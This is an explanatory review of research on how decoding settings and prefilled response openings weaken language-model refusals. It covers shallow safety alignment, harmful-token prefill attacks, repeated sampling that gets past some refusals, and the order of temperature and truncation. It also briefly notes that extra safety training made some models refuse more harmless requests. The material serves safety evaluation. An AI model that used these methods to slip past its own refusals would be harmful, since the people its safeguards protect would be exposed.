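Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, with their base versions. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5, meaning a version that no longer refused, write a harmful answer to each. At every position in an answer, they gave the chat model and the base model the same instruction and the same text so far, and measured how far apart the two next-token distributions were. Their measure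 was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P, Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

Here P is the chat model's distribution and Q is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, where alignment means training a model to refuse.

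Qi and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they made base models start each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful responses fell from 69 to 2 per cent for the Llama 2 base model and from 85 to 1 per cent for the Gemma base model. The models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin a sentence this way don't usually go on to help. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words very likely.

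The probability of a harmful response h to a prompt x shows why this leaves a gap. It is a product of two factors, where h_1 is the response's first token:

P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(rest of h | x, h_1)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. If something then causes h_1 to appear anyway, the protection is gone. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the Llama 2 chat model continue. With five tokens supplied, 42 per cent of the responses were harmful, rising to 52 per cent with ten tokens and 57 per cent with forty. They argue that random sampling can have the same effect by chance. If the settings are loose enough, an unlikely draw will sometimes miss the refusal opening, and the response continues from there.

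Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old models, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the comparison on a closed model, because it needs the base version. The evidence about newer models is indirect. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected refusals from several models and recorded the first token of each. For GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, it was "I" every time. They take this as a sign that advanced models rely on the same shortcut, which seems too strong, because a model with deeper safety training could also begin every refusal with "I" and still be able to refuse later in a response.

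### Why training stops at the opening

One reason is that training examples rarely show a model how to stop after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals start refusing at the first word, since it would be odd to write half a recipe for a bomb and then decline. A similar problem arises in preference optimization when it scores the model's own responses. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces hardly any harmful openings for the training to penalize.

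Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the mathematics of training. Autoregressive consistency is their name for the tendency of a language model to carry on with whatever the response has already begun. In the strict form that they use for their proofs, a base model has this property if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c in each response after which every next token satisfies

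p(y_(t+1) | x, y_1, …, y_t) > 1 − ε

After a certain point, the rest of the response is almost determined, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer.

The loss function, −log p, explains the link to shallow training. Here p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − p. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its response to a harmful request, so the gradient's magnitude is 0.98. After "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.99, which reduces the magnitude to 0.01. Nearly all the learning happens at the opening because the base model can already finish a refusal once it has started.

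Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for instruction tuning and for a common form of preference optimization. After position t_c, the next-token probabilities change with the model's parameters at a rate of at most C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the logits can change. They also show that if the training steps are small enough, the late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training.

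The proof assumes near-certainty, which real models don't reach. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The averages rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that even 0.5 is high for an exact word in open-ended text, since there are usually several ways to say the same thing, and they say the results support a weaker version of their assumption. But with ε at 0.5 the bound becomes C, which every possible distribution satisfies, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. The simpler argument about the push still holds in a weaker form. A token at 0.5 still gets about half the push of a token near zero, so training would affect the opening more than later tokens, but not exclusively.

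Their account also predicts that a refusal should be vulnerable in the middle as well as at the start. To test this, Lyu and colleagues cut off a refusal at a random point, inserted the beginning of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. The Llama 2 chat model and Gemma 2 9B both then produced harmful text more than 75 per cent of the time. Such a switch is unlikely in ordinary sampling, which would have to draw the whole improbable passage one token at a time. A single unlucky draw probably does the most damage at the start of a response.

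### A worked example

Suppose that a chat model receives a harmful request and gives these invented probabilities to the first token of its response: "I" 0.90, "Sorry" 0.05, "Sure" 0.03, "Here" 0.01, and 0.0001 to each of 100 stray tokens that make no sense in context. For now, assume that "I" and "Sorry" always lead to a refusal, "Sure" and "Here" to compliance, and a stray token to gibberish. The table shows the chance of each outcome when the software applies temperature before truncation.

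| Temperature | Rule | Tokens kept | Refusal | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 104 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | Top-p 0.95 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | Top-p 0.98 | 3 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 1 | Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | None | 104 | 47.9% | 11.2% | 40.9% |
| 2 | Top-p 0.95 | 92 | 50.4% | 11.7% | 37.8% |
| 2 | Top-k 20 | 20 | 73.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Min-p 0.1 | 4 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% |
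| 2 | P-less | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Typical, mass 0.2 | 3 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, "I" and "Sorry" together have a probability of exactly 0.95, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps only those two tokens. A top-p of 0.98 also keeps "Sure" and gives it a 3.1 per cent chance. Any top-p from just above 0.95 up to 0.98 gives the same chance, because a small change in a truncation setting has no effect unless it changes which tokens are kept. The increase from zero matters more than its size suggests because someone can repeat the request. At 0.95 they will never get "Sure", but at 0.98 ten attempts have a 27 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

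Raising the temperature can also lift a token over the threshold. With min-p at 0.1, "Sure" is kept only if it has at least a tenth of the probability of "I". At a temperature of 1 it has a thirtieth, and it reaches a tenth at about 1.48. At that point the chance of compliance jumps from 0 to 8 per cent, whereas without truncation it would rise smoothly with temperature.

The effect is different in the rows for temperature 2. Min-p removes all 100 stray tokens, and compliance rises from 11.2 to 18.9 per cent while refusals rise from 47.9 to 81.1 per cent. Both rise because min-p replaces gibberish with readable text, some of which complies. Compliance is no more likely relative to refusal than before, because it already made up 18.9 per cent of the coherent share.

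In practice, the contrast would be greater than the table shows, because an untruncated model can also sample gibberish at every later step. At this temperature, it can't finish a set of instructions, which makes it hardly dangerous but also useless for other tasks.

Howard and colleagues ran into this problem with Llama 3.1 8B, whose default settings use top-p at 0.9 and no other truncation. In a pilot run with ten responses to each of 2,650 prompts, their automatic detector flagged 70.5 per cent of the responses as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 per cent at temperature 2, which left about eight coherent responses out of 26,500. They could measure how well the model refused at temperature 2 only after switching it to p-less sampling, which kept its output coherent. Some of its refusals then turned into coherent answers at that temperature, whereas with the default settings almost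 no refusals or answers would have been readable.

The Qwen and Gemma models in the same study kept their default settings, which combine top-p with a top-k of 20 or 64. In the worked example, a top-k of 20 cuts the share of gibberish from 40.9 to 10 per cent. Such a cap probably explains much of why those models' output stayed readable, although they may also make sharper predictions than Llama 3.1.

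### Truncation strengthens whatever is most likely

Strict settings have made the model safer so far only because the example assumes that it strongly prefers to refuse. The probabilities could instead be 0.90 for "Sure", 0.05 for "Here", 0.03 for "I" and 0.01 for "Sorry", perhaps because a request hides its purpose or because training left the policy unclear. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the model would then refuse 4 per cent of the time. With top-p at 0.95, the same setting that made it perfectly safe on the earlier prompt, it would never refuse.

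The effect is largest for prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer. Under plain sampling, a model might refuse two versions of a request at similar rates, 55 per cent for the first and 45 per cent for the second. If one token leads to a refusal and one to an answer, top-p at 0.45 makes the model always refuse the first version and always answer the second. Anyone who tightens the settings to make a model safer is relying on its most likely response being the safe one.

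Typical sampling is an exception because it can discard the most likely token, and it has the worst result in the table. At temperature 2, the stray tokens raise the entropy so much that "I" becomes too predictable under this rule, while "Here" has almost exactly the average surprisal. With a mass of 0.2, one of the settings that Meister and colleagues tested on stories, the rule keeps "Here", "Sure" and "Sorry" but removes "I". More than half of the responses would then comply. Few people would combine such a small mass with such a high temperature, and this result is calculated from invented numbers rather than measured, but it shows that a truncation rule can remove a refusal to which the model assigns a high probability.

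### The order of temperature and truncation

With min-p at 0.1 and temperature 2, compliance depends on which the software applies first. Applying temperature first gives 18.9 per cent compliance. Truncating first gives none, because min-p then works on the original probabilities, where "Sorry" has only an eighteenth of the probability of "I". That leaves "I" as the only token, and no temperature can bring the others back.

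Common programs apply temperature and truncation in different orders. In its version 0.9.1 source code, vLLM, an open-source program for serving models to many users at once, applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. The documentation of mistral.rs, another program for running models, gives a similar order in *Sampling parameters*: temperature, top-k, then top-p or min-p. But llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, applies temperature after all the truncation rules by default and lets users rearrange the steps. According to *Concept Deep Dive*, a guide from the French AI company Mistral, developers can stack rules, and the order affects the final distribution.

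Truncating before applying temperature can still be unsafe. With top-p at 0.98, "Sure" survives truncation at temperature 1, and then applying a temperature of 2 raises its probability from 3.1 to 12.9 per cent. The order also matters when comparing studies, because the same temperature and min-p value can produce different distributions depending on which is applied first. Howard and colleagues used a later version of vLLM, so if its order is unchanged, they truncated distributions that temperature had already flattened.

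### One token seldom settles the answer

The worked example assumes that the first token determines whether the model refuses, but in real responses it doesn't always. "I" can begin "I'm sorry" or "I'd be glad to". Gu and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 opens its response to a request about bombs with "I'm happy to help!", a cheerful opening that their attack was designed to produce. The model then says that it can't provide the information and ends by recommending concerts in Scotland.

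Gu and colleagues also found that a single token can have a large effect on how harmful a response is. They attacked Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model, with prompts that another language model had rewritten to get past its refusals, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. The average was 4.64 with no intervention, 3.46 when they forced the response to begin with the neutral word "Hi", and 1.34 when they forced one of the model's usual refusal openings, nearly always "I". But a complying token may have less effect than a refusing one. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, even five tokens of a harmful answer led to a harmful response less than half the time. At that rate, the 3.1 per cent chance of "Sure" would mean a 1.3 per cent chance of harm, and "Sure" alone probably has less effect than five harmful tokens.

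Another reason for caution is that the model's internal state reflects a coming refusal before it produces any words. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of each of their seven models at the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal. In all seven models, the classifier scores a random refused prompt higher than a random answered one more than 99 per cent of the time. The information behind the refusal is therefore present in the prompt, and it remains available to the model after a stray "Sure". This result doesn't tell us how often the model uses that information to refuse after that.

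Qwen2.5 7B processes each token through 28 layers, called blocks. Howard and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to convert the state after each block directly into token predictions. In the 17 refusals they examined, "sorry" became the top prediction only at block 22 or 23. They note that this shows when the wording appears but does not locate a point where the model decides to refuse.

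To see how high temperature affects the opening, they sampled responses to 91 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refuses under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, 57 per cent of the samples repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal. Another 19 per cent used different words but still matched a known refusal opening, and the remaining 24 per cent matched none.

Even the 24 per cent includes many refusals. In their main experiments, Howard and colleagues took 1,019 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refuses under greedy decoding, sampled ten responses to each at every temperature, and sorted the responses.

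| Form of response | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with a softer stock phrase | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledgement, then a refusal | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Other refusal | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Coherent response that doesn't refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Degenerate or unclassified | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between temperatures 1 and 2, refusals with a stock opening fall by 25 percentage points, while coherent non-refusals rise by only 2. Most of the responses that lose the stock opening still refuse in other words, such as "I would advise against" or a statement that the request is illegal. If the first few tokens alone determined whether the model refuses, coherent non-refusals would have risen by about as much as stock openings fell.

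The last figure may be somewhat too low, because the panel of judge models that labelled the responses seems to overcount refusals. Howard and colleagues had three people label 50 responses from across their experiments. The panel disagreed with the human majority on five, and it had labelled all five as refusals.

Sampling at high temperature may also change the model's internal activity. Howard and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, to find features associated with refusal. The clearest of these was active at 49 per cent of the first four response positions at temperature 1 and at 41 per cent at temperature 2, while comparable features unrelated to refusal barely changed. The feature was active at 56 per cent of positions in samples that repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26 per cent when the model refused in different words.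 The researchers conclude that sampling at high temperature weakens refusal features. The drop could equally come from the wording, since the feature responds to safety framing and refusal-style phrases, according to an automated description. A feature that partly detects stock phrases will be less active when the phrases change, even if the model is no closer to complying.

Greedy decoding rarely produces responses that begin by complying and then refuse. Howard and colleagues found 31 among 8,512 greedy refusals from the seven models, and in 29 of the 31 the refusal came before any of the requested content. A typical one offers help with creative writing and then declines to write fake reviews. This count does not measure how often a model would still refuse after sampling "Sure" by chance at the start of a response that it would otherwise have begun with "I'm sorry".

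## The view that sampling settings weaken refusals

On this view, a developer who trains a model to refuse can lose part of that protection by choosing the wrong sampling settings. According to Howard and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing settings such as temperature is enough to make open-weight models give substantially more harmful responses. Howard and colleagues have since measured the effect of temperature on newer models.

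### Seven models at three temperatures

The researchers tested seven open-weight chat models: three Qwen models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, three of Google's Gemma 4 models, and Llama 3.1 8B. They turned off step-by-step reasoning mode in the models that had one.

The 2,650 prompts, 1,300 of which a model should refuse, came from three collections. JailbreakBench provided 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, XSTest provided its 450 questions, and WildJailbreak provided 2,000 requests, half of them harmful. WildJailbreak also contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering, but the researchers used only its plain requests. Their results therefore show how sampling affects refusals of undisguised requests.

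Each model first responded to every prompt under greedy decoding. Three small judge models classified each response as a refusal or not by majority vote. This gave a baseline of 1,107 to 1,313 refused prompts per model. The researchers then sampled ten responses to each prompt, using ten seeds, at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

Because judges label gibberish unreliably, they also ran a filter for degenerate text. It flagged a response if, for example, fewer than half of its four-word sequences were distinct, or if another language model assigned an extremely low probability to any stretch of 32 tokens. They then classified each sampled response to a refused prompt as a preserved refusal, a coherent non-refusal, or degenerate or unclear.

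At temperature 2, direct sampling preserved 91.9 per cent of greedy refusals on average. The lowest figure was 83.98 per cent, for Qwen3.8 27B on WildJailbreak, and the highest was 97.87 per cent, for Gemma 4 12B on JailbreakBench. The average rose to 95.1 per cent at temperature 1.5 and 96.8 per cent at temperature 1.

The effect looks larger when someone can ask more than once. The next table gives the any-of-ten rate, defined here as the percentage of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten sampled responses.

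| Model | Truncation | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 17.16 | 21.68 | 25.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 10.86 | 14.92 | 20.55 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.20 | 18.59 | 28.39 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 10.51 | 15.77 | 20.34 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 16.87 | 25.80 | 38.17 |
| Gemma 4 12B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 6.80 | 10.12 | 14.50 |
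| Llama 3.1 8B | p-less | 3.15 | 5.86 | 15.59 |

The temperature 1 column is the best evidence for this view. Temperature 1 is an ordinary setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas few applications run at temperature 2. Six of the seven models also used the truncation settings their developers ship or recommend. Even so, ten attempts got past between 3 and 17 per cent of the refusals.

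Some of this may come from labelling. In the human check of 50 responses, pairs of labellers agreed on only 82 to 90 per cent. A response near the boundary between two labels can change label when sampling changes its wording, even if it gives the user no more help.

The failures are also concentrated on certain prompts, and many other prompts are refused consistently even under repeated sampling. At temperature 2, about 6 per cent of Qwen2.5's baseline responses to harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt carried the same risk, ten attempts at each would produce at least one such response for nearly half of them. The actual figure across the whole baseline was 25 per cent.

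Howard and colleagues' results don't measure the effect of truncation, because each model kept the same truncation setting at every temperature. Comparing models doesn't help much either. Qwen2.5 had tighter truncation limits than any of the Gemma models, yet it had the highest any-of-ten rate of any model at temperature 1.

The most suggestive case is Llama 3.1, whose rate was the lowest at temperature 1 and rose fivefold by temperature 2. This fits p-less sampling, whose threshold falls as the distribution flattens. But Llama's output at temperature 2 was unreadable under its default truncation, so there are no useful results under another rule for comparison.

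### Refusals lost and refusals gained

Greedy-refusal preservation counts the refusals that sampling removes but ignores any it adds. In the earlier example, a model under plain sampling refuses one version of a request 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent of the time. Under greedy decoding it refuses only the first version, so its average refusal rate is 50 per cent with either method. A study that kept only the first version would report that sampling had cut the refusal rate from 100 to 55 per cent.

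Howard and colleagues also report each model's refusal rate across all the harmful prompts, including those it had answered under greedy decoding. The next table combines their results for the three collections.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, greedy | Harmful prompts refused, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.5% | 82.3% |
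| Gemma 4 E4B | 86.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 76.0% |

Every model refused less often at temperature 2, so the effect isn't just a product of how the researchers chose the prompts. But the fall is much smaller on this measure, about 3.5 percentage points on average and about 1 point for two of the Gemma models.

Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts. In an average run at temperature 2, it no longer refused about 76 of those prompts, but it refused about 41 that it had answered under greedy decoding.

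The largest fall in refusals, for Qwen3.8, is partly due to gibberish, which does not count as a refusal. At temperature 2, the filter flagged up to 7 per cent of the model's responses to WildJailbreak prompts. But gibberish can't explain the whole change, because the model's any-of-ten rate excludes it and still doubled between temperatures 1 and 2.

Some of the lost refusals were mistakes, since about one in nine of the prompts in the baselines was harmless. Many of the others may not have been replaced by harmful responses. For the 31 prompts whose greedy response began by complying and then refused, 310 responses were sampled at temperature 2. Of these, 104 were coherent non-refusals, but the judges labelled only 31 as harmful. This is a small and unusual group of prompts, so the proportion may be different for others.

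Sampling can also turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. Among prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of responses at temperature 2 were harmful. The rate is low, but a measure based only on lost refusals would not count these responses.

### Changing the truncation settings

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied truncation directly in *S-EVAL*, a framework for testing model safety. They tested the Qwen and Llama 2 families, drawing on a set of 1,000 harmful prompts in English. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, top-p values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and top-k values of 0, 50 and 100, changing one setting at a time and leaving the other two at their defaults. A judge model decided whether each response was safe. Its balanced accuracy against human labels in English was 88 per cent.

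Safety fell gradually as temperature or top-p rose. As top-k rose, safety fell at first and then levelled off. The results appear only in plots, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

The levelling off makes sense if the model gives most of its probability to a small number of tokens. Once the candidate set includes the likeliest unsafe openings, raising k from 50 to 100 adds only tokens that the software rarely draws. Yuan and colleagues also point out that top-p may remove many of the extra tokens afterwards. The meaning of their lowest setting, a k of 0, is less certain. They appear to treat it as the least random option, but in some common software it switches top-k off.

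The experiment has the same selection problem as greedy-refusal preservation. Yuan and colleagues included only prompts that a model had answered safely under greedy decoding, and they give no results for the others. The score therefore started at 100 per cent and could only fall. The selection also helps explain why the decline was gradual, since a top-p of 0.5 is closer to greedy decoding than a top-p of 1 and will reproduce more of the greedy responses.

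The selection probably removed many prompts. In the main tests, at default settings, Llama 2 13B responded safely to 85.1 per cent of the English prompts and Qwen 14B to 73.5 per cent. Random sampling could have replaced an unsafe answer with a safe one only on the remaining prompts. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so their experiment can't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

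Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment in an appendix to *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* and do not describe any such selection. They tested two small reasoning models, based on Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, after training both further to refuse harmful requests before reasoning. The prompts came from StrongReject, which has 313 harmful requests, and from a harder set of 250 WildJailbreak prompts.

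In the main tests, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the Qwen-based model failed to refuse 5.4 per cent of the StrongReject prompts and 18.8 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts. When Chen and colleagues varied the settings, failures generally became more common as temperature, top-p or top-k increased. Temperature had the strongest effect, and failures on WildJailbreak rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, although safety declined at very high values. These results, too, appear only as a graph.

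Truncation may have had a weaker effect partly because of the temperature at which Chen and colleagues tested it. In the invented example in which "Sure" and "Here" lead to compliance, those two words have a combined probability of 4 per cent at temperature 1 but only 0.4 per cent at 0.6, even with no truncation. If Chen and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.6 while they varied top-p and top-k, a looser cut-off would have added little probability from the tail. The same change in top-p could matter more at temperature 1 or above.

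Other evidence on reasoning models gives less support to the claim about truncation. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that higher temperatures made these models less safe but that top-p and top-k had no significant effect.

### Min-p and typical sampling

Very little evidence exists on how the newer truncation rules affect refusals. An appendix to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares min-p with top-k, but only at temperature 1 and only on one model, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B. In the invented example, min-p let an unsafe opening through only at a temperature of about 1.5, so a test at temperature 1 can't detect that problem.

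The same appendix reports results at different temperatures with top-p fixed at 0.9. For one of the two sets of prompts, the table shows the percentage of answers that a judge labelled unsafe.

| Temperature | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% |

The greedy score of 3.9 per cent shows that this test included prompts that the model answered unsafely even under greedy decoding. With those prompts included, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made no visible difference, but raising it from 1 to 1.3 more than doubled the unsafe rate. At 1.6, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled, which is a separate measure, dropped to zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* attributes that drop to degenerate output, so the fall in the unsafe rate at the same temperature doesn't mean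 that the model became safer.

At temperature 1, switching from top-p at 0.9 to top-k at 50 raised the unsafe rate only from 3.4 to 4.1 per cent. For this model, at least, a moderate rise in temperature had a far larger effect than the choice between those two rules.

No published study appears to have tested typical sampling on refusals. This gap is important because typical sampling did so badly in the invented example.

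## The view that settings matter little beside training

Howard and colleagues found that sampling weakened refusals, but their largest effects came at temperature 2, which few applications use. An opposing view is that ordinary sampling settings barely change how often a model refuses, and that training matters far more. On this view, training sets the probability of every response, and sampling at temperatures of 1 or below mostly produces the likeliest ones. Chance would then affect only prompts that the model is fairly likely to refuse but also fairly likely to answer. Sampling would lose some refusals on these prompts and gain others, so the overall rate would hardly change.

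### Repeated runs of SORRY-Bench

The most direct support comes from checks that Xie and colleagues ran in 2024 on models of that time. Their main results use one response to each of the 440 prompts, usually sampled at temperature 0.7 with no truncation. To see how much chance affected the scores, they ran the test three times on 26 open-weight models. Fulfilment rates varied so little that the researchers call the impact of random sampling generally negligible.

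They also ran six models with greedy decoding. The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | T = 0.7 | Greedy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 23 | +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 36 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 21 | +3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32 | 37 | +5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 67 | 65 | −2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | 65 | −3 |

If sampling weakened refusals, the greedy rates should be lower, but four of the six are higher. Some of these differences are probably noise. Another table in the same paper lists Vicuna at 35 per cent, not 32, which would reduce the largest difference to 2 points.

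The comparison also covers truncation, because greedy decoding is the same as a top-k of 1, the strictest possible cut-off, while a top-p of 1 removes nothing. At temperature 0.7, going from one extreme to the other changed the fulfilment rate by at most 5 points.

However, a stable average can hide a lot of inconsistency on individual prompts. If a model decided half of the 440 prompts by coin toss, its overall rate would still typically vary by only about 1.7 points from run to run, because the random outcomes would mostly cancel out. Three similar scores therefore show that the benchmark gives a repeatable average, but not that a model treats any particular request consistently, which matters if someone can ask repeatedly.

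Xie and colleagues also tested only two temperatures. They say that evaluations should ideally cover a range of decoding settings, but that they lacked the resources to do this.

Other ways of changing how a model runs had much larger effects on the same benchmark. A system prompt that stressed both safety and helpfulness lowered the fulfilment rate by 8 to 16 points in five models. Rewording requests as appeals to logic raised GPT-4o's fulfilment rate by 60 points. Starting the response with "Sure, here is" raised the rate from 12 to 70 per cent for Llama 2 70B, and from 18 to 37 per cent for Gemma 7B.

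That last result supports the idea that a response's opening strongly affects whether the model complies. But sampling could still have only a weak effect if the model rarely produces such an opening at ordinary temperatures.

### Reasoning models

*SafeChain* tested 12 models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For its sampled results, it took five responses to each prompt and scored them in several ways, two of which matter here:

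Safe@1 = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K

Safe@K = 1 if every s_i is 1, and 0 otherwise

Here K is the number of responses, and s_i is 1 if response i is safe and 0 if it isn't. Safe@1 is the share of responses that are safe, while Safe@K counts a prompt as safe only if all K responses are. Averaging either score over the prompts gives a percentage.

*SafeChain* then varied the decoding settings for two of the models. One was R1-7B, a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason. Its Safe@K score fell from 30 per cent to under 20 as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect, but the test may have been too small to detect a moderate one. The other sampled results use sets of only 50 or 60 prompts, and if this experiment did too, a 10-point fall would be five or six prompts.

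The weak effect of truncation fits the first-token account, because a cut-off can exclude an unsafe opening only if that opening is unlikely. At its default settings, R1-7B gave safe responses 35 per cent of the time on StrongReject and 48 per cent on WildJailbreak. Unsafe continuations were therefore among its most likely, and no ordinary top-p value would have removed them.

Chen and colleagues' models had received extra training to refuse, and looser cut-offs made them somewhat less safe. This may be because truncation can make more of a difference to a model that nearly always refuses.

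The effect of temperature is harder to explain. If a single token decided whether a response was safe, a higher temperature should push a mostly unsafe model towards an even split between safe and unsafe responses, making its average response slightly safer. *SafeChain* instead reports that safety got worse. This may be partly due to the measure, Safe@K, which can fall just because the five responses become more varied.

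The reasoning itself is another likely cause. A reasoning model usually starts by discussing the request, so its first token is neither a refusal nor compliance, and sampling can then divert a long chain of thought at many points. The evaluation covers the reasoning as well as the answer. In 22 per cent of the responses that DeepSeek's models gave to StrongReject prompts, the reasoning was unsafe but the final answer was safe, which the first token alone can't explain.

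Safety training had a much larger effect on such models than any of these settings. Chen and colleagues trained six reasoning models and reduced the share of StrongReject requests that got past them from between 26 and 67 per cent to between 3 and 7 per cent. This is better evidence for the importance of training than a comparison of unrelated models, because each model is compared with its own earlier version. Some of the models also refused more harmless requests after the training. For the smaller Qwen-based DeepSeek model, the share refused rose from 4.0 to 11.4 per cent.

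### Fine-tuned models

Training can also remove refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which means they trained the models further on smaller datasets. They used two collections of ordinary questions and answers with no safety-related questions, and trained each model on both. They repeated every training run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench, using both greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.7.

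In every case, fine-tuning made these models substantially more likely to fulfil unsafe requests. Temperature had a smaller effect, which depended on the model. Average harmfulness was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than under greedy decoding for the Llama-based models, but showed no discernible difference for the Mistral-based models.

Even for Llama, the ranges of scores at the two temperatures overlapped so much that, according to Fraser and colleagues, researchers who had trained only one model might have reached a different conclusion. At temperature 0.7, Llama models trained for four passes through the same data scored from 73 to 82 per cent, depending on the seed.

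The content of the training data mattered much more. Fine-tuning on the same questions weakened refusals far less when the researchers replaced the human-written answers with ones Llama generated itself. This suggests that the new material, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, was the main cause.

The temperature comparison was also a mild test, because the sampled runs used min-p at 0.1. If the software applied temperature first, it kept only tokens whose original probability was at least a fifth of the top token's. These settings could therefore produce an unsafe answer only where one was already fairly likely. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried just two temperatures and recommend testing extreme combinations of any settings that users can change.

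### Harmless answers at high temperature

A result at a much higher temperature also seems to support this view. Howard and colleagues sampled responses at temperature 2 to prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and only 0.72 to 1.40 per cent of the responses were harmful. They conclude that there is little risk of high temperatures turning harmless answers into harmful ones.

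This is reassuring for ordinary use, but most of the prompts gave the models little opportunity to cause harm. Qwen2.5 7B answered 1,543 of the 2,650 prompts under greedy decoding, and about 82 per cent of those were harmless requests. Its share of harmful responses was 1.15 per cent. If all of them came from the harmful requests in this group, the rate for those requests would be at least 6 per cent. The low average is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for harmful requests that a model answers safely under greedy decoding.

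### Comparing models with settings

The main argument for this view is that scores vary more across models than they do when the sampling settings change. The next table compares the two.

| Study | Measure | Range across models | Effect of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Unsafe requests fulfilled | under 10% to over 90% | at most 5 points between greedy and T = 0.7 |
| *SafeChain* | Safe@K | 12% to 93% on StrongReject | 30% to under 20% for R1-7B as T rises to 1.2 |
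| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | 3% to 58% | 3.0% to 4.1% up to T = 1, then 8.3% at T = 1.3 |

The figures in the last row for temperatures up to 1 are close to noise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports two greedy runs of the same OLMo 3 model, with 3.0 and 3.9 per cent unsafe answers. But across different versions of that 7-billion-parameter model, the rate ranges from 3.0 per cent for an early instruction-tuned version to 55.7 per cent for one trained by reinforcement learning on general tasks, with the base model at 39.0 per cent.

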